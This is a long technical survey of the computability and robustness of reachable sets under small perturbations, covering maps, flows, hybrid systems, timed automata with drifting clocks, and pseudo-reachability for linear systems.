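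A reachable set usually has infinitely many points, so no program can print them all. *Continuity and computability of reachable sets* (Collins, 2004) therefore uses a standard definition of what it means to compute a set, taken from computable analysis, the theory of computation with real numbers and sets of real numbers. The input is an endless list of ever better approximations to the map and the start. Each entry for the map f is a pair of boxes with rational corners such that f sends the first box into the second. The program reads the list, runs forever, and writes out facts about the answer that it can never retract.

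A program computes a set from inside if it eventually lists every open box that contains a point of the set. It computes a bounded set from outside if it eventually lists every finite collection of open boxes that covers the set. Computing the reachable set from inside confirms that the system can reach an open target, and computing it from outside can confirm that the system never leaves a safe region.

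With both lists, a program can draw the set at any resolution. For each pixel, it continues until it has either found a point of the set in the pixel or one of its neighbours, or proved that the pixel itself is empty. At least one of these must happen, so the program finishes the drawing in finite time. Deciding whether the set touches the pixel itself might take forever, because the set might only touch the pixel's edge. According to Blanc and Bournez, a system is robust in their sense if a computer can draw its reachability relation in this way.

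Collins proves that a program can compute the closure of the reachable set from inside for every continuous map. If the exact trajectory enters an open box after i steps, so does the trajectory given by any sufficiently close approximation to the map and the starting point. A program that tries every i with increasing precision will eventually confirm the visit. The theorem also covers maps that allow several next states, which can represent a controller's choices or the effects of a disturbance.

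For flows, Collins assumes that the velocity is Lipschitz. Without this assumption, a program may be unable to confirm that a reachable state is reachable. For example, let ẋ = √|x| + c, starting at x = 0. If c = 0, the state can rest at 0 for any time a and then rise as (t − a)²/4, so at time t it can be anywhere between 0 and t²/4. If c is slightly negative, the state sinks towards −c² and never rises. When c is exactly 0, a program that has read finitely many digits of c cannot rule out a tiny negative value, so it can never confirm that positive states are reachable.

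### The tightest enclosure

Computing the reachable set from outside is harder, because the set can jump when the map changes by an arbitrarily small amount. Collins uses the map x → c + x + x² − 9x⁴, which is like the one above except that the last term stops the motion near 1/3. We start between −1/3 and 0. If c is slightly negative, the trajectory settles just below 0, and if c = 0, it approaches 0. If c is positive, however small, the trajectory passes 0 and settles near 1/3.

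Suppose c is 0 and a program reads the digits of c one by one. If the program printed an enclosure of the reachable states that ended below 0.3, it would do so after reading finitely many zeros. It would also print that enclosure for a positive c that begins with the same zeros, and there the enclosure would be wrong. So a program that never makes a mistake cannot print such an enclosure when c is 0.

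The chain-reachable set doesn't have this problem, and Collins gives an algorithm that computes it from outside whenever it is compact. The algorithm searches for open regions U, built from finitely many boxes, that contain the start and whose closure the map sends into U. If U is bounded, a positive gap separates the image of its closure from everything outside U. Noise smaller than this gap cannot push a trajectory out of U, so U contains every chain-reachable point. Collins also proves that these regions fit around the chain-reachable set as closely as we like, so their intersection is exactly this set.

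In the x + x² example, every such region U must contain the interval from 0 to 1/2. U contains the exact trajectory, so its closure contains 0. The map sends 0 to itself, so 0 must lie in U. Since U is open, it also contains some points just above 0. If U ended at some b below 1/2, its closure would contain the interval from 0 to b. The map sends that interval onto a longer one, which U would have to contain, so U cannot end at b.

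*Optimal Semicomputable Approximations to Reachable and Invariant Sets* (Collins, 2007) proves that when the chain-reachable set is compact, no other method can find a tighter enclosure from approximations of the map. When a program prints an enclosure, it has read only finitely many facts about the map, so the enclosure must be correct for every map that fits those facts. Maps here may allow several next states, so the maps that fit include slightly noisy versions of the original. However small the noise, these versions can reach every chain-reachable point, so a correct enclosure must contain the whole chain-reachable set.

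The reachable set is therefore computable from both sides only if its closure equals the chain-reachable set. Collins calls a reachable set robust when this equality holds. The condition is weaker than Asarin and Bouajjani's robustness in one respect, because points that the trajectory approaches but never hits do not affect it. For example, the halving map started at 1 has a robust reachable set in Collins's sense, but the query from 1 to the single point 0 is not robust in Asarin and Bouajjani's sense.

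Compactness matters too. In another of Collins's examples, a state above 0 may either stay put or return to 0. Noise can slowly carry such a state to any distance from 0, so the chain-reachable set from 0 consists of all nonnegative numbers. If we change the map only near some huge number, so that states there can also move to points between −1 and 0, those points become chain-reachable. A program that has examined only a bounded part of the line cannot rule out such a change further out, so it can never prove that −1/2 is unreachable.

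All these negative results assume that the program receives only approximations. If it receives c as a fraction, it can check whether c is positive, which is enough to approximate the reachable set in the example above as closely as we like. Collins points out that we cannot simply add such a check to a general algorithm, because no algorithm can decide from approximations whether a function is a polynomial with rational coefficients. Someone has to tell the program which kind of input it has. The 2007 paper adds that where the approximate problem is uncomputable, the exact answer is not robust and may have no physical meaning.

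### Yes-or-no questions for smooth systems

In *Robust computations with dynamical systems*, Bournez, Graça and Hainry study a decision problem, whereas Collins studies how to draw a set. Their systems are maps and flows on the box [−1, 1]ᵈ, defined by a Lipschitz function f that an algorithm can compute to any precision. A digit code turns a word of 0s and 1s into a starting point. The system accepts the word if the trajectory from that point comes within 1/4 of the origin. For every other word, the trajectory must stay at least 1/2 away. Because of this gap, the algorithm never has to decide whether a real number lies exactly on a border.

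They prove that limit acceptance is co-semidecidable and that a robust system accepts a decidable set of words. For maps, the proof uses the same kind of grid as for piecewise-affine maps, but here f is curved and its values are known only approximately. With cells of width 1/n, the algorithm computes f at the centre of each cell with an error of at most 1/n, then draws arrows from that cell to all cells within (K + 2)/n of the result, where K is the Lipschitz constant of f. The behaviour of the grid again lies between that of the map under two levels of noise.

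For a flow, they record the state once per unit of time and treat the result as a map. This map is again Lipschitz, with constant e^K, and an algorithm can compute it with Euler's method, which approximates the curve by many short straight segments. The argument assumes that an accepting trajectory stays near the origin once it arrives, since a brief visit could fall between two recorded times.

Limit reachability is no easier for flows whose velocity has derivatives of every order. For any semidecidable set of words, Bournez and colleagues build such a flow whose limit language is the complement of that set. The flow is a smooth version of the drifting map. The paper works out the effect of noise only for the drifting coordinate and refers to earlier simulations for the three coordinates that simulate a Turing machine. If the proof is right, limit reachability is undecidable even without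 the jumps of piecewise-affine maps.

*Computation with perturbed dynamical systems* (2013) adds a converse: for any decidable language, some computable system robustly recognises it. Its abstract calls robustness equivalent to decidability. The equivalence holds for languages, not individual systems, since a non-robust system can also recognise a decidable language.

### Grazing contact in hybrid systems

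For smooth maps and Lipschitz flows, the states reachable in a fixed time vary continuously with the system and the initial conditions, so the reachable set can jump only if time is unlimited. Collins and Lygeros use an example in the plane to show that hybrid systems lack this property, in *Computability of finite-time reachable sets for hybrid systems*.

The state (x, y) moves with velocity (1, 2x), and a discrete jump raises y by 1. The system may jump anywhere in its guard, the region y ≤ 1. We start at x = −1 with height y = s and look at the height after two units of time. Without a jump, the state follows the parabola y = x² + s − 1. It reaches its lowest height, s − 1, at time 1 and returns to height s at time 2. For s = 2, the lowest point just touches the guard. The system may jump there or continue, so the final height can be 3 or 2. For s = 2.000001, the state misses the guard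 by a millionth, so the final height can only be 2.000001.

Changing the rule for grazing contact does not remove the problem. If the guard is y < 1, the start s = 2 allows no jump and leads only to height 2, but any slightly lower start allows a jump. Collins and Lygeros prove that, under suitable continuity conditions, a program can compute the finite-time reachable set from outside if the guards and domains of motion are closed, and from inside if they are open. Neither choice allows both in general, but both are possible if every trajectory crosses the guards at an angle and no jump falls exactly at the end of the time interval.

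The reachable set can also change discontinuously where a trajectory grazes the edge of the region in which continuous motion is allowed, or where two guards overlap. Collins and Lygeros note that the affected starting points usually have measure zero, so a randomly chosen one would almost surely avoid the problem. But a class of systems with no such points would have to be quite restrictive. *Semantics and Computability of the Evolution of Hybrid Systems* (Collins, 2011) gives each hybrid system two semantics, a lower one computable from inside and an upper one computable from outside. The upper one is appropriate for a safety proof because it includes both outcomes at a grazing contact.

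### What refinement can prove

Many verification tools cover the reachable states with boxes or polyhedra and check whether the cover avoids the unsafe set. If the cover meets the unsafe set, they retry with smaller pieces. Suppose the chain-reachable set is compact and the unsafe set is closed. If the two sets are disjoint, a positive distance separates them, and a method that converges to the chain-reachable set will eventually prove safety. If they share a point, every correct enclosure computed from approximations contains that point, so no refinement can prove safety.

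Both cases occur for the map x + x² with start −1/2. If the unsafe states are those between −0.22 and −0.20, they lie between −0.25 and −0.1875, two consecutive states of the exact system. Noise of up to 0.008 per step cannot push the system into them, so a fine enough cover proves the system safe. If the unsafe states are instead those from 1/4 to 1/2, the exact system is still safe, but every cover will include them, however small its boxes. A user who sees only the failed attempts cannot tell whether smaller boxes would work.

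An exact argument proves safety in the second case, because the map sends the interval from −1/2 to 0 into itself. But this proof has no margin at 0, and it fails for the map x + x² + c with any positive c. Whether the failure matters depends on how long the system runs. Within 1,000 steps, noise below about 10⁻⁵ per step cannot move the state from −1/2 to the unsafe region, so a tool that limits the number of steps can prove safety for that period.

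The theorems guarantee that refinement eventually succeeds, but not that it does so quickly. In 2005, Collins and Lygeros expected even highly optimised algorithms to be useful only for very robust systems or in low dimensions. They also pointed out that most hybrid-system tools of the time used floating-point arithmetic without controlling its error, so the tools' enclosures lacked the guarantee that the theory requires.

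## Timed automata with drifting clocks

Timed automata are a standard model of systems with strict deadlines, and exact reachability is decidable for them when clocks are perfect. Real clocks run slightly fast or slow, and in 1998 Anuj Puri showed that an error state that is unreachable with perfect clocks can become reachable with any drift, however small. He also gave an algorithm that computes the limit-reachable states. It stops on every automaton that meets a mild condition on its loops, even if the automaton is not robust, whereas the procedure for piecewise-affine maps can run forever if the map is not robust.

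### Clocks, guards and regions

Alur and Dill proposed timed automata in *A theory of timed automata* (1994). A timed automaton has finitely many locations, joined by edges, and finitely many clocks that all advance at rate 1. An edge can have a guard, such as x ≤ 2, which the clocks must satisfy when the automaton takes the edge. It can also reset some clocks to 0. Taking an edge is instantaneous. A state consists of a location and a value for each clock.

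There are infinitely many states, but if the guards compare clocks only with whole numbers, three facts about the clock values are enough to predict what can happen next. These are the whole-number part of each clock, which clocks are exactly at a whole number, and the order of the fractional parts. Clock values that agree on all three form a region. For example, x = 0.3, y = 1.6 and x = 0.5, y = 1.9 belong to the same region, because in both y will reach 2 before x reaches 1. Two states with the same location and region satisfy the same guards, and as time passes they go through the same regions in the same order.

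Two clocks that never exceed 3 have 67 regions: 16 points, 33 line segments and 18 triangles. The region graph, whose nodes are pairs of a location and a region, is therefore finite, and searching it decides exact reachability. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of clocks, and exact reachability is PSPACE-complete.

### Twenty-six times round a loop

De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues, in *Robust Safety of Timed Automata*, illustrate the effect of drift with an automaton that has two clocks, x and y, and three locations, here called A, B and Error. It starts in A with x = 1 and y = 0, and it has three edges:

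- from A to B, if x ≤ 2, resetting x
- from B to A, if y ≥ 2, resetting y
- from B to Error, if x = 0 and y ≥ 2.

With perfect clocks, Error is unreachable. The automaton must leave A by x = 2, when y is at most 1, so it enters B with x = 0 and y ≤ 1. It can return to A only when y reaches 2, at least one time unit later, so x is then at least 1 and the argument repeats. The edge to Error needs x = 0, which holds only on entering B, when y is at most 1.

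Now let the rate of each clock be anywhere between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. This is the ε-perturbed system for a differential equation in which every velocity is 1. Suppose ε = 0.01, x always runs 1% slow, y always runs 1% fast, and the automaton stays in A as long as it can and leaves B as soon as it can.

| Loop | x at the start of the loop, in A | y on entering B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.020 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 1.061 |
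| 3 | 0.921 | 1.101 |
| … | … | … |
| 25 | 0.050 | 1.990 |
| 26 | 0.010 | 2.030 |

On the 26th loop, the automaton enters B with x = 0 and y above 2, so it can take the edge to Error. If the time unit is a second, this takes less than a minute. In general, each loop lowers the starting value of x by 4ε/(1 + ε). Error is therefore reachable for every ε above zero, though with a drift of one part in a million it takes about 250,000 loops, or nearly six days. A model checker that assumes perfect clocks would correctly report that the model is safe, but a device built from the model with this drift could fail within a week.

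If we change the last guard to y ≥ 3, the automaton becomes robustly safe. At the start of a loop, x cannot be below 0, so y is at most 2(1 + ε)/(1 − ε) when the automaton enters B. This bound is less than 3 for any drift ε below 20%.

### Adding whole regions to the reachable set

No general algorithm can treat ε as an unknown and compute the values for which the automaton is safe, because parametric model checking is undecidable even for timed automata with three clocks and one parameter (Kordy, Langerak and Polderman, 2010, *Re-verification of a Lip Synchronization Protocol using Robust Reachability*). Puri instead asked which states are limit-reachable.

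The loop in the example shows how to find them. Suppose the automaton is in A with y = 0 and x = β, where β is between 0 and 1. With perfect clocks, it can leave when x = 2, enter B with y = 2 − β, wait until y = 2, and return to A with x = β again. The exact automaton never reaches a state with β below 1, because β starts at 1 and cannot decrease. But from each of these states it could return to the same state, like the points of the identity map x → x, so arbitrarily small drift can carry the automaton from any of them to any other.

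Puri's algorithm adds such regions whole. It always includes a region's boundary.

1. Build the region graph and find its cycles. Let J consist of all regions that are exactly reachable from the start.
2. Look for a region on a cycle that touches J but does not lie inside J. If there is none, stop. Otherwise add the whole region to J.
3. Add everything that is exactly reachable from J, and go back to step 2.

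In the example, the states in A with y = 0 and x between 0 and 1 form a region on a cycle, and this region touches J at the starting point x = 1. The algorithm adds the region to J, and from there the exact automaton can enter B with x = 0 and any y up to 2. Error then joins J if the guard is y ≥ 2, but not if it is y ≥ 3. There are finitely many regions, so J can grow only finitely many times and the algorithm always stops.

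Its correctness depends on every cycle in the region graph resetting every clock at least once. Some states on a cycle of regions cannot return to themselves, and the proof that J contains nothing superfluous has to deal with them. De Wulf and colleagues show that an exact trajectory leads from each of these states to one that can return to itself, and that another leads to each of them from a state that can. The automaton can move between states that return to themselves a little at a time, by shifting the times of the resets on each loop.

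The other half of the proof shows that J is large enough. Over a bounded number of steps, a trajectory with very small drift stays close to an exact one. A longer trajectory must visit some region twice, so it follows a cycle. If it has stayed close to J until then, the cycle touches J, and the algorithm has already added the cycle's regions to J. The trajectory therefore never gets far from J.

Deciding whether a location is limit-reachable is PSPACE-complete, as is the exact problem. As in the grid search for maps, the algorithm does not have to store the whole graph. Beyond what the exact problem requires, it must check whether neighbouring regions lie on cycles. To prove hardness, De Wulf and colleagues simulate a Turing machine whose tape is only as long as its input. They use one clock per cell, with a value near 3 for one symbol and near 6 for the other. The automaton resets every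 clock in each round, so timing errors do not accumulate.

### Gaps in the original proof

De Wulf and colleagues found several of Puri's proofs too sketchy to complete, and one of his lemmas was false. The lemma matters because the algorithm computes a limit, whereas an engineer wants to know that some positive drift is safe. Proving this from the limit requires a gap between J and the bad states. Both are finite unions of zones, which are sets defined by whole-number bounds on the clocks and on the differences between clocks. Puri claimed that two disjoint closed zones are always at least 1/2 apart.

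With three clocks, the zones {x = 1, y = z} and {x = y, z = 0} have no common point, since x would have to equal both 1 and 0. But (1, 1/3, 1/3) lies in the first zone, (2/3, 2/3, 0) lies in the second, and the two points differ by only 1/3 in each coordinate. De Wulf and colleagues prove that the correct bound on the gap between disjoint zones is 1/n for n clocks. Puri's conclusion needs only a positive gap, so it still holds that some positive drift is safe if J contains no bad state.

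This step also requires closed sets. Swaminathan, Fränzle and Katoen, in *The Surprising Robustness of (Closed) Timed Automata against Clock-Drift*, describe an automaton with a single location that resets both its clocks, x and y, whenever x reaches 2. The bad states are those with y > 2. With perfect clocks y always equals x, so y never exceeds 2. Any positive drift allows y to exceed 2 and is therefore unsafe. But the excess shrinks to zero with ε, so no single bad state is reachable for every ε, and the limit set contains no bad state. *Dynamical properties of timed automata revisited* proposes a different algorithm for automata whose guards may contain strict inequalities, which Puri's algorithm cannot handle.

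Puri's algorithm is impractical for automata with many clocks because it builds the region graph. Kordy and colleagues' prototype, based on the model checker UPPAAL, uses a version that works with zones, each of which usually covers many regions.

### From an enlarged guard to a program

Besides drift, Bouyer, Markey and Sankur's *Robustness in Timed Automata* lists measurement errors and execution times that are longer or shorter than expected as sources of timing error. To cover these, De Wulf and colleagues enlarge every guard by an amount Δ, so that x ≤ 2 becomes x ≤ 2 + Δ and y ≥ 2 becomes y ≥ 2 − Δ. In the example, each loop then lowers x by 2Δ even if the clocks are perfect. With Δ = 0.05, the automaton can reach Error on the tenth loop. De Wulf and colleagues prove that drift alone, enlarged guards alone and both together all give the same limit set, so Puri's algorithm works for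 all three.

In earlier work, De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin connected Δ with the hardware. Their model of a controller is a program that repeats a simple loop: it reads a digital clock, evaluates the guards and takes one of the edges that are open. Each round takes at most Δ_L, and the clock updates at least every Δ_P. If the clock does not drift, the automaton with guards enlarged by Δ covers everything this program can do, provided that

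Δ > 3Δ_L + 4Δ_P.

A similar condition holds for a drifting clock. If a round takes at most 1 millisecond and the clock updates every millisecond, any Δ above 7 milliseconds is enough. The example with the guard y ≥ 3 is safe for every Δ below 1/3 of a time unit, so this hardware is easily fast enough if the unit is a second. A safety proof for one value of Δ also covers all faster hardware, because a smaller Δ never adds reachable states.

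The algorithm shows only that a suitable Δ exists, and that Δ may be too small for any available hardware. The correctness proof gives an explicit value, but for the example with y ≥ 3 its formula yields less than 10⁻¹⁹⁴, although the true limit is 1/3. *A Parametric Counterexample Refinement Approach for Robust Timed Specifications* (Traonouez, 2012) reports that a later method computes the largest safe value, but only for automata without nested loops. Traonouez's own method approximates this value by finding how a specification fails under a given perturbation and then lowering the perturbation.

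Traonouez also gives an example where no positive Δ works. A coffee machine must serve the coffee within 6 time units after the customer chooses a drink, but it accepts a coin until that deadline. If the coin arrives exactly at time 6, the machine has to serve the coffee instantly. Measuring the deadline from the insertion of the coin fixes the problem. *Controller Synthesis in Timed Büchi Automata* (2024) lists a related repair problem as future work: taking an automaton that no controller can keep working under perturbation, and making some of its components exact so that a controller can.

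A system that fails the robustness test may still be possible to implement. De Wulf and colleagues enlarge all guards, including those that describe the environment, so their analysis covers errors that may never occur. They acknowledge that a detailed model of a particular platform might be enough to prove the system safe where their method fails.

### How long the clocks run unattended

The effect of clock drift accumulates over time. Swaminathan and colleagues prove that if all guards and bad sets are closed, a safety proof for exact clocks also holds for drifting clocks over any fixed number of steps, provided the drift is below a bound that depends on that number. In the example with y ≥ 2, a million loops take about 23 days, and Error stays unreachable for that long if the drift is below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

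Many real systems also resynchronise their clocks regularly, for example through communication protocol messages. In the loop above, x falls a little further behind y on every round, and the automaton reaches Error only because nothing corrects the accumulated drift. Swaminathan and colleagues model resynchronisation as a bound on the relative drift between clocks. They prove that, for closed automata and every bound below 1, the exact analysis is correct however long the automaton runs. De Wulf and colleagues' claim that a non-robust system like the one with y ≥ 2 cannot have a correct implementation is too strong for devices with a limited lifetime or regularly resynchronised clocks.

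## Linear systems with a bounded error at every step

A linear system multiplies its state by the same matrix A at every step, whereas a piecewise-affine map can apply a different rule in each region. The Skolem problem is to decide whether the trajectory s, As, A²s, ... from a starting point s ever hits a given hyperplane through the origin (a line in the plane, a plane in space), where A, s and the hyperplane all have rational coefficients. No one knows whether an algorithm can solve every instance.

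Algorithms are known up to dimension 4, and *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem* (2026) still lists dimension 5 as open. Simulation can confirm that the trajectory hits the hyperplane, so the hard part is confirming that it never does. If c is a vector perpendicular to the hyperplane, the numbers uₙ = c·Aⁿs form a linear recurrence sequence, in which each term is a fixed linear combination of the previous d terms, and uₙ is zero exactly when the trajectory hits the hyperplane at step n. An algorithm can find any zeros that recur at regular intervals. There are only finitely many others, but no known method can determine in general when the last one has passed. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) mentions an algorithm for all dimensions that relies on a strengthened form of the Cramér–Granville conjecture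 about gaps between primes. The algorithm is impractical, and if the conjecture is false, it might give wrong answers or never stop.

With arbitrarily small noise at every step, the problem is decidable in every dimension. In *The Pseudo-Skolem Problem is Decidable* (2021), D'Costa, Karimov and colleagues give an algorithm that always stops and needs no robustness assumption.

### Pseudo-orbits

An ε-pseudo-orbit of s is a trajectory of the ε-perturbed system from x₀ = s. It follows xₙ₊₁ = Axₙ + dₙ, where each error dₙ has size at most ε. "Pseudo-reachable" is another word for limit-reachable: for every ε > 0, some ε-pseudo-orbit hits the target. After n steps the state is

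xₙ = Aⁿs + dₙ₋₁ + Adₙ₋₂ + ... + Aⁿ⁻¹d₀.

The system multiplies each error by A at every later step, so the total effect depends on whether A shrinks, preserves or enlarges errors. A change of coordinates splits A into blocks, each with a single real eigenvalue or a pair of complex ones. The absolute value ρ of the eigenvalue is the block's growth factor. If a block only stretches by ρ and rotates, errors of at most ε per step can add up to ε(1 + ρ + ... + ρⁿ⁻¹) after n steps. For ε = 0.001, this gives the following distances from the exact state.

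| ρ | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0065 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁹⁸ |

For x → 0.9x, the accumulated error never exceeds 10ε, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Starting from 1, the exact trajectory passes 0.5 between step 6 (0.531) and step 7 (0.478). With ε = 0.001, every perturbed state is within 0.01 of the exact one, so no perturbed trajectory reaches 0.5. As with the halving map, 0 is the only point that arbitrarily small noise adds to the reachable set.

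A rotation of the plane has ρ = 1. The exact trajectory stays on a circle around the origin, but noise can move the state outwards by ε at each step. With ε = 0.001, a state that starts at the origin can be at distance 1 after 1,000 steps. Noise can also move the state inwards, so it can bring any state to the origin and from there to any other point. Every point of the plane is therefore pseudo-reachable.

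The same holds for blocks with a repeated eigenvalue of size 1, such as (x, v) → (x + v, v), where x is a position and v a speed. Starting from x = 0 and v = 1 with ε = 0.001, noise can reduce the speed to 0 in 1,000 steps. By then the object has travelled about 500 units, and noise can push it back to x = 0 in about 500,000 more steps. A similar trajectory run backwards leads from the origin to any position and speed.

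For x → 2x, the accumulated error grows, but so does the state. Starting from 1, the exact state after ten steps is 1,024 and the accumulated error is at most 1.02. An error at the first step has the same effect as an error half as large in the start, an error at the second step has the same effect as one a quarter as large, and so on. Together, the errors shift the start by less than ε. The exact trajectory jumps from 4 to 8, and no noise below 1/3 can make it hit 5. Arbitrarily small noise adds no reachable points unless the start is exactly 0, from which it can reach every point.

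If a matrix has several blocks, the state must reach the target in all of them at once. D'Costa and colleagues solve this by holding a block at 0, where A does not move it, until the others are ready. They find that a point off the exact trajectory is pseudo-reachable if and only if its component is 0 in every block with ρ < 1 and the starting point's component is 0 in every block with ρ > 1. Checking whether a single point is pseudo-reachable takes polynomial time. An older algorithm by Kannan and Lipton also solves the exact problem in polynomial time.

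### Hitting a hyperplane

A hyperplane can be pseudo-reachable even if none of its points is. One example uses the matrix that doubles lengths and rotates the plane by the angle whose cosine is 3/5, about 53.13°. The exact trajectory from (1, 0) never hits the vertical axis, because no whole-number multiple of this angle points exactly along it. After 22 steps, the state's direction is 1.14° from the axis, but the state is about 4.2 million units from the origin, so it misses the axis by about 83,000 units.

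A small error at the first step can close this gap. If the error turns the state by 1.14°, all later states turn by the same angle, and the trajectory hits the axis at step 22. The state has length 2 after the first step, so an error of 0.04 is enough. At step 83 the direction is within about 0.2° of the axis, so a first-step error just over 0.007 is enough. Multiples of the rotation angle come arbitrarily close to the direction of the axis, so the axis is pseudo-reachable. But as the error shrinks, the trajectory hits the axis farther and farther from the origin, and no single point of the axis can be hit for every ε.

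The general algorithm considers only the blocks that affect the distance to the hyperplane. It then looks at the largest ρ among them.

- If it is below 1, noise and state both end up near the origin. A hyperplane through the origin is pseudo-reachable. For any other hyperplane, the algorithm computes a number N of steps after which sufficiently small noise can't produce a hit, and it checks the first N exact states.
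- If it is 1, the hyperplane is always pseudo-reachable.
- If it is above 1, the algorithm divides the distance to the hyperplane by its rate of growth, as we did above by looking at angles. What remains is a combination of rotating terms, plus terms that fade away.

If the combination of rotating terms comes arbitrarily close to 0, a small early error can close the gap, and the hyperplane is pseudo-reachable. If the combination eventually stays above some positive bound, then after a computable number of steps neither the fading terms nor small noise can bring the distance to 0, so again only finitely many steps need checking. D'Costa and colleagues distinguish the two cases using Kronecker's theorem on simultaneous approximation, which implies that the rotating terms come arbitrarily close to every point of a certain set defined by polynomial equations. An algorithm can compute the minimum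 of the combination on this set.

The difficult case in the exact problem is a combination that comes arbitrarily close to 0, because it may never equal 0. For pseudo-reachability, the answer in this case is immediately yes.

### Targets with several or curved boundaries

Unsafe regions often take more than one equation to describe. A semialgebraic set, such as a disc or a box, is defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. *The Pseudo-Reachability Problem for Diagonalisable Linear Dynamical Systems* (D'Costa, Karimov and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to all semialgebraic targets when the matrix is diagonalisable, meaning that its blocks only stretch and rotate. The theorem also covers affine maps x → Ax + b. Without noise, b can be absorbed into a larger matrix by adding a coordinate that always equals 1, but noise would make that coordinate drift, so affine maps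 need their own proof. Limit reachability is decidable for a single affine rule but undecidable when different regions have different affine rules.

In each block of a diagonalisable matrix, the possible effects of the noise after n steps fill a disc or an interval whose radius is given by the sum in the table above. The exact state is harder to describe because its angle keeps changing. The proof therefore enlarges the set of reachable states by replacing the actual angles with all the combinations of angles that the trajectory comes arbitrarily close to. The enlarged set at time n is described by a formula in n and powers such as ρⁿ, without sines or cosines. By a property from logic called o-minimality, such a formula can't alternate between true and false forever. For any given ε, the enlarged set therefore either always meets the target from some time on or never does from some time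 on.

If the enlarged set meets the target at no late time for some ε, only finitely many steps remain, and the algorithm checks whether the exact trajectory hits the target or its boundary. If the enlarged set meets the target at all late times for every ε, the target is pseudo-reachable. To hit it with noise ε, we use half the noise to copy the errors that bring the enlarged set for ε/2 to the target. We then choose a late time when the actual angles are close enough to the required ones for the other half to correct the difference. This works only because the assumption holds for ε/2 as well as for ε.

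The proof fails for repeated eigenvalues like those of the position-and-speed block, because nobody has found a suitable formula for the accumulated noise. In continuous time, D'Costa and colleagues reduce the problem to exact reachability within a bounded time. Deciding that requires Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials. Even within a bounded time, an exact trajectory may touch a hyperplane without crossing it, and *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2020) notes that the problem easily becomes decidable if such contact is excluded.

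### A noise level fixed in advance

We can ask whether errors of at most 0.1 at each step can drive the system to the target, or whether errors can do so for every bound ε above zero. D'Costa and colleagues showed in 2022 that the first question is as hard as a difficult part of the Skolem problem.

In one example, each step rotates the state and multiplies its length by 0.9, and a barrier lies at distance 1 from the origin. With ε = 0.1, noise can push the state towards the barrier by up to 0.1(1 + 0.9 + ... + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n steps, so noise alone always leaves a gap of 0.9ⁿ. The exact motion from a nonzero start also has a size proportional to 0.9ⁿ, so it might close the gap at some step or always fall slightly short.

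The proof constructs a system from a recurrence sequence uₙ whose eigenvalues all have the same absolute value. In this system, the remaining gap to the barrier equals uₙ², up to a positive factor, so the state reaches the barrier if and only if the sequence has a zero. An algorithm that decides reachability for given noise levels would therefore solve the Skolem problem for this family of sequences, many of which no known method can handle.

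In this example, the difficulty occurs only at ε = 0.1. When ε is smaller, the errors stay a fixed distance short of the barrier while the exact motion fades, so a finite check is enough. When ε is larger, the errors alone eventually cross the barrier.

*Positivity of Second-Order Nearly Linearly Recurrent Sequences* (Shirmohammadi and Worrell, 2025) studies recurrences in which each new term may deviate from the exact rule by any amount in a given range, and asks whether all the resulting sequences stay at or above zero. If the range contains only 0, this is the exact Positivity problem for linear recurrences, which is open from order 6 upwards. The problem with a fixed range therefore includes the exact problem as a special case, unlike a problem that asks about every ε above zero.

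They solve the problem for order 2, where each term depends on the previous two. One of their examples is a system in the plane that rotates the state by the same 53.13° as above, halves its length and then adds r times the vector (2, 3), where the noise r can take any value between −1 and 1 at each step. The worst value of r is always −1 or 1. Starting from the origin, the first coordinate can pass 4 at step 11 but always stays below a limit of about 4.003. Shirmohammadi and Worrell prove that this limit is transcendental, meaning it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients. The limit therefore can't equal a threshold given as a fraction, and computing enough digits always shows which of the two is larger. The proof gives no estimate of how many digits that takes.

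### An error in the starting point only

When only the initial state is uncertain, an error of 0.001 shrinks toward zero under x → 0.9x. Under x → 2x it grows, with much the same effect as errors at every step. The two kinds of noise differ most for a rotation, where an initial error keeps its size and the state always stays within 0.001 of the exact one, but errors at every step can eventually take the state to any point.

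*On Robustness for the Skolem, Positivity and Ultimate Positivity Problems* (Akshay, Bazille and colleagues, 2022) studies whether all trajectories that start in a ball around a given point avoid a hyperplane (Skolem) or stay on one side of it (Positivity). They prove that an algorithm can decide whether some such ball exists, however small. If the input specifies the ball, both problems are "Diophantine hard" at order 6 and above: an algorithm for either would let us compute how closely fractions with small denominators approximate certain transcendental numbers, which nobody knows how to do. Other researchers had already shown this hardness for exact Positivity, but not for any version of the Skolem problem.

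The size of the ball matters for a geometric reason. Each step n rules out the starting points on one side of a plane. In the order-6 recurrence that Akshay and colleagues use, these planes approach the surface of a round cone as n grows. If the ball lies strictly inside the cone, only finitely many planes can cut it. If the ball touches the cone, infinitely many planes come close to the point of contact, and whether one of them cuts the ball depends on how closely the multiples of the rotation angle approach the direction of that point.

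D'Costa and colleagues also showed in 2022 how to decide, for all matrices and semialgebraic targets, whether arbitrarily small changes to a single starting point can make the trajectory reach the target. Repeated eigenvalues cause no difficulty here because there are no later errors to accumulate. *Verification of Linear Dynamical Systems via O-Minimality of the Real Numbers* (Karimov, 2024) extends this result to bounded sets of starting points and gives an algorithm that approximates the largest safe margin around the starting set to any desired precision.

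Karimov also computes a critical margin, below which all trajectories avoid the target from some step on. If the given margin is smaller, the algorithm finds such a step and checks the earlier ones. If it is larger, some trajectory hits the target. The number-theoretic difficulty remains only when the given margin equals the critical one, so the hard balls of Akshay and colleagues must have exactly the critical radius. If such a ball is shrunk by a billionth of its radius, Karimov's algorithm can answer the resulting question.

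## Nonlinear hybrid systems with bounded disturbances

A hybrid system can follow a different nonlinear law of motion in each mode, so the eigenvalue methods for a single matrix do not apply to it. Several algorithms can still check its safety, and they stop on every input whose answer stays the same under small disturbances. As with maps, which inputs qualify depends on which disturbances the definition allows. The definitions differ most when the system starts at the edge of the unsafe region, which happens routinely in proofs about control programs.

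### Shortcuts through noise

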